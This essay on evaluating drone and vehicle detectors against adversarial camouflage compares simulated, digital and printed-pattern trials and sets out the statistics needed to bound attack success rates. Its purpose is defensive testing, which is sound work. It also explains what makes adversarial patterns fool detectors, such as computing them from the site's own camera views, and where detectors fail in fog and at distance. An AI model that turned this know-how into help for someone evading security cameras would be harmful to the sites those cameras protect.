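Geometry is the simplest part, but the software still needs checking. The decal study used AirSim, an open-source simulator for drones and cars that runs in a game engine. To check it, the researchers placed large markers at known positions in a virtual city and compared where the markers should have appeared with where they did. AirSim's coordinates for objects were offset from its coordinates for the camera by a constant 40 metres, which would have put every pattern in the wrong place. After the researchers corrected the offset, the average error was less than one pixel.

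Materials determine how much light a surface reflects and in which directions. A matt panel looks similar from all sides, while a glossy one can turn white when it reflects the sun. Light comes from the sun, the sky and reflections off the ground, and the ground reflections matter a great deal for the shaded underside of a drone. The air between the object and the camera scatters light, which adds haze and reduces contrast. *Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection* (2025) describes a renderer that models all of these effects for vehicles and other targets seen from drones.

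The camera then turns light into an image. In *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, the model adds noise from the random arrival of light and from the electronics, amplifies the signal, and rounds it to the sensor's brightness steps. A security camera typically also sharpens the picture, suppresses noise, adjusts the colours and compresses the video, usually with settings the manufacturer doesn't publish.

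Motion is easy to overlook because a simulator can produce perfectly sharp stills. The decal study set the camera's position directly for each frame instead of flying it, so the images contain no motion blur. It also used only clear weather and three times of day. A drone trial would need spinning rotors, tilt, vibration and a camera that lags slightly behind the target.

A simulated trial can include thousands of frames and still cover few objects. The test set in the decal study contained 2,534 cases but only three vehicles, a box truck and two pickups. The researchers note that their uncertainty ranges could exclude zero only if the effect held for each of the three. A site that expects several types of drone therefore needs to simulate several airframes.

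### Game engines and reconstructed scenes

Game-engine simulators build their scenes from artificial objects. Many studies of patterned cars use CARLA, a simulator for urban driving. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-PGA* that CARLA's scenes differ from real ones, and that earlier methods ignored or simplified lighting, neglected the camouflage's material, and aimed only for good average performance.

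Their alternative, 3D Gaussian splatting, uses photographs to reconstruct the object as a large cloud of soft-edged blobs, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. The software adjusts the blobs until their rendered images match the photographs, and can then show the object from new angles. In the ordinary version, however, a blob's colour includes the effect of the lighting when the photographs were taken, and can change with the viewing direction. An attack might exploit this to produce a pattern with different colours from different sides, which no printed sticker could reproduce.

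Lou and colleagues therefore store the surface's own colour separately from its roughness, metallic shine and the direction it faces, so that the renderer can light the same surface in new ways. A second model adapts the background to the new lighting. The method also samples difficult conditions more often than easy ones, so that a pattern that succeeds from most angles doesn't fail badly from a few.

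The main comparison used 4,320 images of cars produced in CARLA for each method, covering six kinds of weather and light, four distances, ten camera heights and eighteen directions. Mean average precision over six detectors was 0.613 for the bare car. The new camouflage lowered it to 0.068, and the best earlier method lowered it to 0.133. The new method's figure rose to 0.126 without relighting and to 0.097 without the extra sampling of difficult conditions, so both features seem to help the attack.

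For this comparison, the researchers reconstructed the car from CARLA images and tested it in CARLA to give all the methods the same starting point. They also trained the background model on 21,600 pairs of CARLA images. The results show that the attack works well in CARLA, the simulator they criticise, but they don't show that reconstruction is more realistic than a game engine.

Newer detectors also withstood the camouflage much better. Average precision fell from 0.90 to 0.74 for one large general-purpose model, DINO, and from 0.94 to 0.67 for another, GLIP. The researchers had computed the pattern against a much older detector, YOLOv3, so these figures measure transfer, and a direct attack might lower precision further. Even so, they are a reason not to apply an average over six older detectors to a modern one.

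The researchers also printed the camouflages, stuck them on a 1:24 scale model car, and took about 1,200 photographs for each method. YOLOv3's average precision was 0.913 for the bare car and 0.284 with the new pattern. They report no size-matched control, but average precision was still 0.833 with one rival camouflage on the same kind of model car. Covering a car with a printed design therefore doesn't necessarily lower average precision much, and most of the new pattern's effect probably came from its design.

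The older methods also ranked differently in the photographs than in simulation. A camouflage called ACTIVE was less effective than two others, GCAC and GRAC, in CARLA but much more effective on the model car, where average precision was 0.33 with ACTIVE, 0.56 with GCAC and 0.63 with GRAC. (Two tables in the paper assign the simulated scores to different methods, but ACTIVE is the weakest of these three in both.) A tester who printed only the pattern that did best in simulation could have missed a more dangerous one, so it would be wiser to print several of the best candidates.

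Lighting may explain part of the change. With GCAC, the detector's average precision on the model car was 0.23 in normal light and 0.82 in low light. With the new method, it varied less, from 0.18 to 0.36. A simulated trial under one kind of light would be inadequate for a site that has to operate around the clock.

None of this involved a flying drone. The virtual cameras were 5 to 20 metres from a car, close enough for the pattern to cover many pixels. A quadcopter would be harder to reconstruct, because its thin arms and fast rotors give the software little surface to work with. The method is a promising way to produce realistic test images of drones, but someone still has to show that it works for them.

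### Changing only the fog

Comparisons between simulated and real pictures often change many things at once. A simulator is more informative when the tester changes one condition and holds the rest fixed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) took clear video of drones, filmed from the ground, from a public dataset, added ten levels of artificial fog, and ran the detector on the same frames each time. Their study involves no adversarial patterns, but its design would suit a test of them.

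The fog follows a standard formula for light scattering:

foggy pixel = clear pixel × T + fog brightness × (1 − T), with T = exp(−β × d)

T is the share of the object's light that gets through, β is the density of the fog and d is the distance through it. When T is 0.1, the contrast between a drone and the sky falls to a tenth of its original value.

The researchers trained one version of YOLOv5 on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy images, three times each. The table shows each version's average recall. The second column is calculated from the study's formula for the centre of a frame 1,920 pixels wide.

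| Fog | Contrast left at the centre | Recall, trained on clear images | Recall, trained with fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Lightest level | 11% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Third level | 5% | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Fifth level | 2% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Heaviest level | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Training with fog greatly improved detection in moderate fog and reduced mean average precision in clear weather only slightly, from 0.567 to 0.515. In the heaviest fog, mean average precision was 0.022 without fog training and 0.093 with it, so neither version would help a guard much.

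Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that detectors lose most of their reliability in light to moderate fog, but their simulated fog may be thicker than that description suggests. The dataset has no measured distances, so the fog formula assigns each pixel an invented one, largest at the centre of the image and almost zero at the corners. Most of the drones are near the centre, where even the "lightest" fog removes 89% of the contrast. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance over which 5% of a light beam gets through. By that measure, a drone 300 metres away would lose this much contrast when visibility was about 400 metres, which is thick fog.

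As a check, the researchers spread the fog evenly over the image at the same ten densities. Mean average precision fell from 0.492 in the lightest fog to 0.114 in the heaviest. The first level caused about 17% of the total loss, compared with about 36% with the original fog. So the detector does fail as fog thickens, but the study can't establish at what visibility a site should stop relying on its cameras. To find that threshold, a tester would need real distances, perhaps from radar tracks, and fog levels in metres of visibility.

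The artificial distances also affect the comparison between large and small drones. Detection of small drones didn't suffer disproportionately in this study, but the researchers call this result inconclusive. In real fog, a drone that looks small is often far away and therefore behind more fog, which the formula leaves out. The researchers also combined day and night footage, although fog probably affects the two differently.

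A trial of adversarial patterns could use the same frames and fog levels, each with a bare drone, a control and a pattern. Fog reduces the contrast of the pattern too, so the pattern might lose its effect. But fog also lowers the detector's confidence, so even a weak pattern might push the drone below the detection threshold. Only a test can show which effect is stronger at a given visibility. Heavy fog would also leave few frames in which the detector finds the drone without a pattern, and only those frames can be used to measure an attack's success. Out of 1,000 frames with a drone, the detector trained on clear images would find about 920 in clear weather, 380 at the third fog level and 10 at the heaviest, which is too few for a reliable success rate.

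### What each kind of trial leaves out

Digital and simulated trials have different gaps, and some of them are easy to miss because the finished picture looks convincing.

| Feature | Digital trial | Simulated trial |
|---|---|---|
| Gloss | The photograph shows the real object's shine, but the pasted pattern has only what the software adds | Depends on the material model, which may not match the actual print |
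| Print error | Missing unless the tester measures the printer | Missing unless the tester measures the printer |
| Sensor processing | Already in the photograph, but the pattern never went through it | Missing unless the tester models the camera |
| Video compression | Already in the photograph, but the pattern never went through it | Missing unless the tester compresses the video |
| Background | Real | Artificial in a game engine, partly real in a reconstruction |
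| Flight vibration | Affects the original footage, but often not the pasted pattern | Missing unless the tester programs it |

The gaps between digital trials and real conditions may make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. Compression tends to remove fine detail, which may weaken a pattern, but it also blurs a small drone, which may make the drone easier to hide. A reflection can wash out the pattern or make the drone stand out against the sky. A digital result is therefore not necessarily the worst case, even though the pattern is cleaner than any real print.

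Some gaps between these trials and real site conditions are easy to close. The tester can run the finished video through the site's encoder, at the installed settings, before passing it to the detector. In a digital trial, the original video should be uncompressed, since otherwise the background is compressed twice and the pattern only once. The tester can also record the vibration of the real camera mount on a windy day and apply the same movement to the rendered frames.

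Gloss and print error are harder to simulate, because the tester must first print a sample and photograph it under different light. The sensor's internal processing is even harder to simulate when the manufacturer keeps it secret. The tester can instead show the finished images to the real camera on a screen, although the screen limits brightness and colour. Physical trials with printed patterns avoid that problem, and testers need them anyway to find out how far they can trust the simulated results.

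## Physical trials with printed patterns

Published physical trials give very different results. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du and colleagues laid printed sheets on car roofs and lowered a detector's confidence by up to 80%. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues put a slightly larger sheet on the roof of a Jeep and found no frame in which it worked.

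These trials used vehicles seen from above, not drones seen from the ground. But much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers designed the trials, and a drone trial could go wrong in the same ways.

### Recording comparable flights

A physical trial needs matched recordings of the bare object, the object with a control panel of the same size as the pattern, and the object with the pattern. For a drone, the tester flies the same airframe along the same path three times within a few minutes. The control should weigh as much as the patterned panel, because extra weight and drag change how the drone tilts. The order of the flights should vary so that the patterned drone isn't always flown last, when the sun is lowest. A second bare flight at the end of each set shows whether the light has changed.

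Closely matched test photographs are easiest to take indoors. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera photographed model vehicles with and without a printed decal from the same camera position, seconds apart, so the light and automatic exposure were the same in both pictures.

Du and colleagues had less control outdoors. At one of their two locations, they used 4,699 video frames of patterned cars but only 526 of unpatterned ones, or about three minutes against 21 seconds at 25 frames per second. They filmed the patterned cars in sun and shade, both parked and moving, so there can't have been much unpatterned video to compare with each condition. If the unpatterned cars happened to be in better light, the pattern would seem more effective than it was.

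The tester also has to log the distance, viewing angle, light, direction of the sun, and the camera's zoom and exposure settings. The drone's flight log provides its position and tilt at the time of each image if the drone and camera clocks are synchronized.

It helps to have a second way of measuring distance. The decal researchers had planned to calculate the camera's position from a printed frame of markers, but they had reassembled the frame wrongly. They recovered the distance from the known length of the vehicle instead:

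distance = focal length in pixels × actual length / length in pixels

The 2-degree lens in the earlier example has a focal length of about 55,000 pixels. A drone 0.35 metres wide that covers 64 pixels is therefore about 300 metres away.

The same formula is the reason for using scale models. A 1:24 model photographed from 2 metres covers as many pixels as the full-size vehicle would from 48 metres. However, gloss, haze and vibration don't shrink with the model, so it may still look different from the full-size vehicle in the picture.

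Pictures from the same camera position are no more independent than frames of one flight. The decal study's main physical result rests on 21 pairs of pictures from only seven camera poses. The decal lowered the detector's confidence by 0.024 on average, and the uncertainty range just excluded zero. Nearly all of that drop came from one pose, where confidence fell by 0.150, so a tester who used only that pose would have reported a clear effect. In each of the other six, the average change was at most about 0.01, and the average across those six was 0.003.

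A drone trial should repeat the flights on other days, with a second airframe and fresh prints. Three finishes (bare, control and pattern), three distance bands, two kinds of light and five repeats make 90 flights. If each takes five minutes, including the battery change, the 90 flights take seven and a half hours, not counting weather delays.

The tester should run the detector on the first clean recordings before continuing. The decal researchers also wanted physical results for a segmentation model, but they could not report a success rate because the model outlined the bare vehicle well enough in only 5 of 24 pictures. They recommend checking the model on clean images before the session.

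### Measuring the printer's colours

The tester should print the colour chart on the same surface as the pattern and measure it before computing the pattern. Measuring the colours afterwards would show how far the print differs from the design but wouldn't reduce the difference. In the decal study, the typical colour in a pattern computed with a generic list was 8.0 units from the nearest colour the printer could produce, on the scale where a difference of about 1 is barely noticeable. When the pattern was computed with the measured list, the typical difference was zero.

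In the simulated trials, the measured colours made the attack stronger against some models and weaker against others. The decal researchers suspected that the printer's smaller, duller range of colours had forced the software to rely on broad shapes, which stay clearer at a distance. To test this, they computed eleven more patterns with different lists of colours and tried them on one segmentation model.

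The results didn't support it. More vivid colours worked about as well as the printer's own, with success rates of 14% to 15%. Varying the number of colours from 3 to 32 produced no trend. But three lists that differed mainly in hue, with the same number of colours and similar lightness and vividness, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%.

The researchers can't explain why the choice of hues matters so much, and they computed each of these patterns only once. Still, the tester shouldn't assume that a result from one printer holds for another with a similar colour range. The tester should measure the colours again after changing the printer or the surface. The tester should also photograph the chart outdoors with the site's camera, because a scanner measures colours under its own lamp.

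### A decal that added almost nothing

The decal researchers tested their patterns in simulation on eleven models: six ordinary segmentation models, one that takes text prompts, and four detectors. They tried three prompts on the text-prompted model, for a total of thirteen test conditions. They computed the main patterns using inside knowledge of one segmentation model and one detector, RetinaNet, so the results for the other models measure how well the patterns transfer.

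For the detectors, the computed design added very little to the effect of an ordinary cargo marking of the same size:

| Detector | Raw success, measured colours | Control | Net, measured colours | Net, generic colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 points | 2.1 points |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 points | 1.9 points |
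| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 points | 2.6 points |

The net values come from unrounded rates. The computed design hid the vehicle from FCOS barely more often than the ordinary marking did. Even with RetinaNet, whose internals the attackers knew fully, the design hid the vehicle less than two percentage points more often than the ordinary marking.

The sharp fall in success with height and angle described earlier applies to a segmentation model. With the camera almost directly overhead, the success rate had already dropped to 18% at heights of 30 to 40 metres and to 7% at 40 to 50 metres. Time of day mattered less, with rates of 17% in the morning, 12% at midday and 11% in the evening.

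The detectors' rates stayed between zero and 11% at every viewing angle, with no comparable fall, and two rose slightly at the steepest angles. RetinaNet's rates for the pattern and the control were close at every height and angle. A site therefore can't use the segmentation results to work out the distance beyond which its own detector is safe.

For the physical trial, the researchers printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and took 24 pairs of pictures, with and without the decal, under three kinds of lighting. They took 21 of the pairs from distances that corresponded to heights within the simulated range. RetinaNet found the vehicle in both pictures of all 21 pairs. The sample is too small to rule out the 12% success rate the researchers quote from simulation, since the upper bound on the physical rate is 13%.

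The other three pairs were photographed from closer than the simulated range. The detector found the bare vehicle in two of them, and in one of these the decal lowered the score from 0.570 to 0.356, below the detection threshold of 0.5. The researchers excluded all three pairs because of their distance and calculated no rate from them. One success in two pairs doesn't establish that the decal works at close range, but it would be a good reason to test there.

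The researchers took all the pictures from almost directly overhead, indoors and on a driveway. They put the decal on a cargo bed, although they had computed it for a roof. They make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

The models were also easy to detect. RetinaNet's score was at least 0.95 in 20 of the 24 clean pictures, whereas the only successful attack started from a clean score of 0.570. A small drone in haze may score much closer to the detection threshold even without a pattern, so a drone trial should include such cases.

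### On the roof or around the car

Du and colleagues used three real cars and filmed at two locations. They filmed one from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and the other, a car park, from a drone at 60 metres. They printed a roof patch measuring about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and three long strips to lay on the ground around a car.

Woo and Lee later ran similar digital trials with the same two designs and a third. They conclude that the strips around the car were the strongest design in digital trials, while the roof patch was stronger in physical ones. Du and colleagues evidently made the physical measurements, although Woo and Lee describe the filming as if they had done it themselves. Woo and Lee's table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven of its values match the earlier paper, as do the frame totals of 5,225 and 2,126.

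This affects how much evidence there is. The decal researchers cite Du and colleagues as evidence that such attacks work physically, and Woo and Lee as independent evidence of a large gap between digital and physical results. Both claims rest on the same videos. The safest comparison is between the digital and physical results that Du and colleagues obtained themselves. The table shows the average fall in the detector's score for a car:

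| Location and patch | Digital, random patch | Digital, computed patch | Physical, computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

The digital and physical columns use slightly different formulas, so small differences between them mean little. On the street, the roof patch seems to have kept almost all of its effect, while the strips lost a good deal of theirs. In the car park, the roof patch worked about as well as expected on one car and much less well on the other two.

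Woo and Lee suggest that the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. That is plausible, although the physical result for the strips comes from only two parked cars in sunlight. This difference matters little for airborne drones, because an intruder can't place a pattern on the sky. It matters more at a perimeter, where somebody could lay a pattern on the ground beside a vehicle.

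The digital ranking also depends on the measure. Woo and Lee found that the strips lowered the score more than the roof patch did, by 86% compared with 73%. But the roof patch lowered average precision slightly more, from 56.2% to 6.0%, while the strips lowered it to 7.5%. The reversal in ranking between the digital and physical trials is therefore less clear than their conclusion suggests.

A random roof patch alone cut average precision from 56.2% to 20.0%, nearly three quarters of the loss caused by the computed patch. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed designs, but their average precision figures don't support that for the roof patch or for the strips, where random colours produced about 60% of the loss.

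There is a similar problem with their conclusion that including simulated weather when computing a patch doesn't help the attacker. The fall in score supports it, but the patches computed with weather produced the lower average precision in all six comparisons. This evidence doesn't justify leaving weather out of the attack when testing a detector.

### A sheet too small for its design

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, filmed their Jeep from a drone on a desert property in California. Most of the footage came from about 122 metres up, and the 22 videos included bright glare, dust and trees that partly hid the vehicle. The team tested several prints on four versions of Faster R-CNN, a detector design from 2015. The main patches were 1.2 metres square.

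The team checked whether the prints were faulty. Close-up phone pictures of the patches produced many false detections, as intended, while a picture of a white wall produced none. Patches pasted digitally into the desert images also worked. But a phone picture of the Jeep with several patches attached showed no false detections on them, so the problem seemed to be the patches' size in the image or the lighting.

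Size is the more likely cause. The researchers computed one patch, 160 pixels wide, on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres. At that scale, the patch would be 48 metres wide on the ground, about 40 times the width of the 1.2-metre print. Seen from 122 metres through an 84-degree lens, similar to those on many small camera drones, the print would be only about 11 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame.

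In a digital example, the attack failed after a much smaller change, when the team shrank either the patch or the background image to 89.5% of its original size. They had computed most of the patches at a single size, and including several sizes for some patches didn't improve the results.

The test also did not match the patches' design. The patches mainly created false detections on themselves, which could draw the detector away from real objects nearby. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a Jeep this way would make no practical sense, because a successful patch would replace one detection on the roof with several. They attached the patches to the Jeep to film them against many backgrounds.

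In their digital tests, the smaller patch cut average precision from 0.71 to 0.14 for the detector trained on images from a low-flying drone, but it cut average recall only from 0.77 to 0.74. The patch caused many false alarms but left most vehicles detectable. Its failure to hide a Jeep in the desert is therefore weak evidence about patches designed to hide objects.

The paper's trial shows that a patch can work on a computer and in a close-up but fail completely from the air. The trial is too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that, with current models and methods, adversarial patterns don't pose a serious threat to overhead detectors. A drone trial should include the same kind of close-up check, then move the camera back in steps to find where the effect disappears.

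### Covering more of the object

An attacker could try to compensate for distance by covering the whole object with a pattern. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a full-size Peugeot 307 in printed camouflage for *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* They describe their preprint as the first systematic measurement of such a wrap on a real car, since earlier researchers had mostly used scale models.

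The team had computed the camouflage for a different car, so they matched the doors, roof and other panels of the two vehicles, stretched or turned each piece to fit, and blended the joins. They then used a neural network to enlarge the design, which they had sized for a model at about 1:24 scale. For the outdoor tests, they turned the car to face north, south, east and west, and photographed it from all sides at two distances and from a rooftop about two storeys up.

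Di and colleagues report that the camouflage still had a measurable effect on the real car, but a much weaker one than in the digital tests. They attribute the drop to moving the design between vehicles, outdoor conditions and the robustness of the detectors. The trial changed all of these together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Enlarging the design may also have weakened the effect, because the network added fine detail that wasn't designed to fool a detector.

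For a drone trial, the tester should compute the pattern for the actual airframe at its final print size. A second trial could put the same pattern on a different drone model to show how much effectiveness an attacker loses by designing for the wrong one.

Defenders can train a detector to find the adversarial patterns themselves. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tested this with 24 patches computed to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.55 for bare vehicles, 0.38 for vehicles with patches and 0.68 for the patches themselves. Most patches were easier to find than the vehicles they were meant to hide. Larger and more opaque patches hid the vehicles better but were also easier to find.

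This was a digital trial, and 22 of the 24 patches were partly transparent, which an ordinary opaque print can't reproduce. Two black-and-white patches escaped the second detector almost completely, with F1 scores of 0.13 and 0.12. Van Etten suspects they differed too much from the ten patches used to train that detector. One of the two also hid the vehicles better than any other patch in the set, so an attacker can sometimes hide both the object and the pattern.

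### Why the trials disagree

The main physical trials differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain their results:

| Object | Camera position | Pattern | Detector | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three real cars | 40 and 60 m up | Roof sheet of about 1 m² | YOLOv3 | Scores fell by 25% to 80% |
| Real Jeep | Mostly 122 m up | Roof sheet of about 1.5 m² | Faster R-CNN | No visible effect |
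| Two die-cast models | Equivalent to 21 to 49 m up | Most of a cargo bed | RetinaNet | No success in 21 pairs |
| Real Peugeot | On the ground and on a rooftop | Whole car | Several | Much weaker than digital |

Distance probably explains part of the Jeep result, but not the failure on the die-cast models, whose equivalent distance was close to that of the successful street trial. Pattern area doesn't determine the outcome either. The sheet on the Jeep was larger than the one that worked on the cars, and the wrap on the Peugeot was far larger than both. Lou and colleagues found a strong effect when they covered a car completely, but the car was a scale model, and the effect varied greatly between camouflages.

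The results seem to depend more on how closely the trial matched the conditions for which the attacker had computed the pattern. Du and colleagues computed theirs from hundreds of images of the two trial locations, taken from the same heights as in the trial. Hartnett and colleagues used satellite and aerial datasets, then filmed in a desert. The decal researchers computed their patterns for simulated roofs and tested them on a model's cargo bed, while Di and colleagues computed theirs for one car and tested them on another. With so few trials, this is only the most likely explanation.

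An intruder who can film near a site, or buy the same camera, could prepare as thoroughly as Du and colleagues did. A demanding trial should therefore compute the pattern from images taken by the site's own camera along the expected flight paths. If that pattern fails to fool the detector, this is much more reassuring than the failure of a pattern made for somewhere else.

The detectors' age doesn't explain the results well. The strong effect on real cars was on YOLOv3, from 2018, while the older Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet withstood the printed patterns. Newer detectors did better in the simulation by Lou and colleagues, but the attackers had computed the camouflage for YOLOv3. Du, Hartnett and the decal researchers didn't film a pattern computed directly against a recent detector, so their results don't show how a new product would perform against one.

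Du and colleagues tested random patches digitally but didn't print one as a control, which makes their strong results harder to interpret. In the car park, the digital random patch lowered scores by 51%, about as much as the printed design did on one car and twice as much as it did on another. For those two cars, any brightly coloured sheet might have had the same effect. On the street, the printed roof patch lowered scores by at least 66%, compared with 29% for the digital random patch, so the design probably mattered there. Filming a printed random sheet on the same cars would have shown much more firmly whether the design made a difference.

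## When simulated trials can replace physical ones

How far simulated trials can replace physical ones depends on what the tester wants to learn. A simulator can help find the conditions in which a detector is weak, rank detectors or patterns, and estimate how often the installed detector will miss a patterned drone. The last of these requires by far the most physical evidence. The same reasoning applies to digital trials.

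### Finding weak conditions

Simulation can be used to search for conditions in which a detector might fail, because real flights can then check the results. If the detector misses a simulated drone at 400 metres against a low sun, the tester flies a real one in the same conditions. A false lead wastes a few flights, but a real weakness that the simulator fails to reproduce is worse, because nobody will think to test for it. The tester should therefore check that the simulator reproduces failures already seen at the site, and keep some flights for randomly chosen conditions in which the simulation shows no problem.

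*AdvScene* (2026) describes a method suited to this search. The method reconstructs a real scene from photographs and tests whether one fixed patch still works under each viewing condition. Existing photo collections can't easily support this because they don't let a tester move the camera step by step around the same patch in the same scene.

The tester should also compare how well the detector finds an unpatterned drone in real and rendered images. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that publicly available YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 models performed worse on images from the driving simulator CARLA because simulated and real data differ. If a detector often misses rendered drones even without a pattern, almost any pattern may hide them, and the simulation will show weaknesses that don't exist at the site.

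### Ranking detectors and patterns

Simulated trials can rank the candidates correctly even when every miss rate they produce is wrong. Zheng and colleagues printed a patch, photographed it with a phone and compared defences on 540 frames. Defences that had done well in digital trials generally did well on these frames too. The exception was PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches and so fell behind many of the others.

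The ranking of attacks by effectiveness can also differ between simulation and physical trials. In *R-PGA*, the camouflage ACTIVE did much better on a model car than its simulated results suggested, and Woo and Lee report that the ranking of two patch designs reversed.

A tester who wants to rely on a simulated ranking needs physical results for several of the same patterns. Three are too few, because two unrelated rankings of three patterns will be identical one time in six. With five patterns, they will be identical one time in 120. All the prints should come from the same printer, because *REAP* (2022) lists differences between printers among the drawbacks of existing physical tests.

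### Why matching averages aren't enough

A simulated miss rate can be far from the real one. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested the same patches pasted into images and printed out, and the printed patches had less than a quarter of the effect on each detector's confidence. The pasted patches lowered YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55, but the printed ones lowered it only to 0.88. For Faster R-CNN, confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.77 with the pasted patches and to 0.93 with the printed ones.

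Even if the simulated and real averages match, the simulator may be badly wrong in the conditions an intruder would choose. Suppose a pattern hides a simulated drone in 10% of encounters in each of four distance bands, while the real rates are 1%, 3%, 6% and 30%. Both averages are 10%. An intruder who has rehearsed will choose the band with the 30% rate, which the simulation understates by a factor of three. The tester should compare simulated and physical results separately in each band.

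Finding no significant difference between the simulated and physical miss rates also isn't enough, because a small trial will rarely detect a difference even if one exists. If the simulated and physical results differ in a tenth of matched encounters, the tester would need about 150 encounters per band to show that the two miss rates agree to within five percentage points.

### How much a run of failed attacks proves

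Suppose a pattern never hides the drone in n independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With any higher success rate, a run with no successes would be even less likely. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer when n is large.

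| Independent trials, no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 21 | 13.3% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If no attack succeeds, the tester needs 59 trials for a bound of 5% and 299 for a bound of 1%. Each trial must be an attackable case, meaning one where the detector finds the bare drone. If it does so only 90% of the time, getting 59 trials will take about 66 matched encounters. If one attack succeeds, the tester needs 93 trials for the 5% bound and 473 for the 1% bound.

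The 90-flight plan in the previous section included 30 flights with a pattern, five for each combination of distance band and light. If the pattern failed every time, the upper bound on its success rate would be just under 10% for the whole mix, but 45% for any one combination. Lowering the bound to 5% in all six combinations would take 354 patterned flights, or nearly 30 hours at five minutes each, even without the bare and control flights.

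A simulator can reduce the number of physical flights needed. The tester could make 59 flights in the combination that looks worst in simulation and ten in each of the other five, for a total of 109. If no attack succeeded, the upper bounds on the attack success rate would be 5% for the first combination and 26% for each of the others. Ten flights can't establish that a combination is safe, but they have an 89% chance of producing at least one successful attack if the true rate is 20%, so they would probably expose a large error in the simulator.

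These bounds cover misses from any cause. To estimate a design's net effect, the tester also needs results for the control, and the uncertainty depends on how often the pattern and the control hide the drone in the same encounters. In the earlier example with a net success of 10 points, the 95% interval is roughly 6 to 14 points if the pattern hid the drone wherever the control did, but roughly 1 to 19 points if each hid it in many encounters where the other didn't.

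### Which trials count as independent

The decal study's 0 of 21 successes gives the bound of 13.3% only if the 21 pairs of pictures are independent. They came from seven camera poses. If pictures from the same pose always gave the same result, there would be only seven trials, and the bound would be about 35%. The right value probably lies between the two. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

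n / (1 + (m − 1) × c),

where m is the number of trials in each group and c is the correlation between results within a group. With three pictures per pose and c = 0.5, 21 pairs are worth about 10.5 independent ones, and the bound is about 25%.

How the trials should be grouped also depends on the claim being tested. The study used two model vehicles, so for a claim about vehicles in general, there are arguably only two independent trials, and the bound is 78%.

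Passes on the same afternoon share the same print, airframe and weather. If the correlation c between passes on the same day is 0.1, 100 passes are equivalent to about 34 independent ones when spread over five days, and about 71 when spread over twenty. Spreading the flights out can therefore help as much as doubling their number. A run without any successes gives no estimate of c, but the tester can get a rough one from the detector's confidence scores.

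The physical decal result is also very weak evidence about the simulator's accuracy. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* quotes a simulated success rate of 12.1%, at which 21 independent pairs would produce no success about 7% of the time. But that rate seems too high for RetinaNet, the detector used in the physical trial, whose overall simulated rate was 5.1%. At 5.1%, 21 pairs would produce no success about a third of the time.

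Distinguishing a rate of 12.1% from zero would take an estimated 100 or so attackable pairs. If 12 attacks out of 100 succeeded, the 95% interval would run from about 6% to 20%.

### Correcting the estimate with paired trials

A tester with both kinds of trial can combine them using control variates, a standard statistical method. The tester flies n physical encounters and simulates the same n encounters, with the same distance, angle, light and pattern. The tester then simulates k further encounters drawn from the same mix of conditions. The estimated miss rate is

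physical rate + β × (simulated rate in the further encounters − simulated rate in the paired encounters).

Suppose the detector misses the drone in 20% of 100 physical flights, in 25% of the matching simulations, and in 30% of many further simulations. The simulator overstates the miss rate by five percentage points on the same flights. But the miss rate is also five points higher in the further simulations than in the matching ones, which suggests that the 100 flights were easier than the usual mix. With β = 0.74, the corrected estimate adds 0.74 of this second difference to the physical result, giving 20% + 0.74 × 5%, or 23.7%.

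The weight β determines how strongly the simulated results affect the estimate. Let F be the physical result of an encounter (1 for a miss, 0 for a detection) and G the simulated result. If the further simulations are so plentiful that their average is almost exact, the remaining uncertainty comes from F − βG, whose variance is

Var(F) − 2β × Cov(F, G) + β² × Var(G).

This variance is smallest when β = Cov(F, G) / Var(G), which reduces it to Var(F) × (1 − r²). Here r is the correlation between F and G, which is high when the detector misses the simulated drone in the same encounters as the real one. The example's β corresponds to r = 0.8.

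With r = 0.8, the variance falls to 36% of its original value, so 100 flights do the work of 100 / 0.36, or about 278. With r = 0.3, they do the work of only about 110. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive the formula for a limited number of simulations, in which the factor becomes 1 − r² × k / (k + n). The table shows how many flights 100 paired flights can replace:

| Correlation r | With 400 further simulations | With unlimited simulations |
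|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 108 | 110 |
| 0.6 | 140 | 156 |
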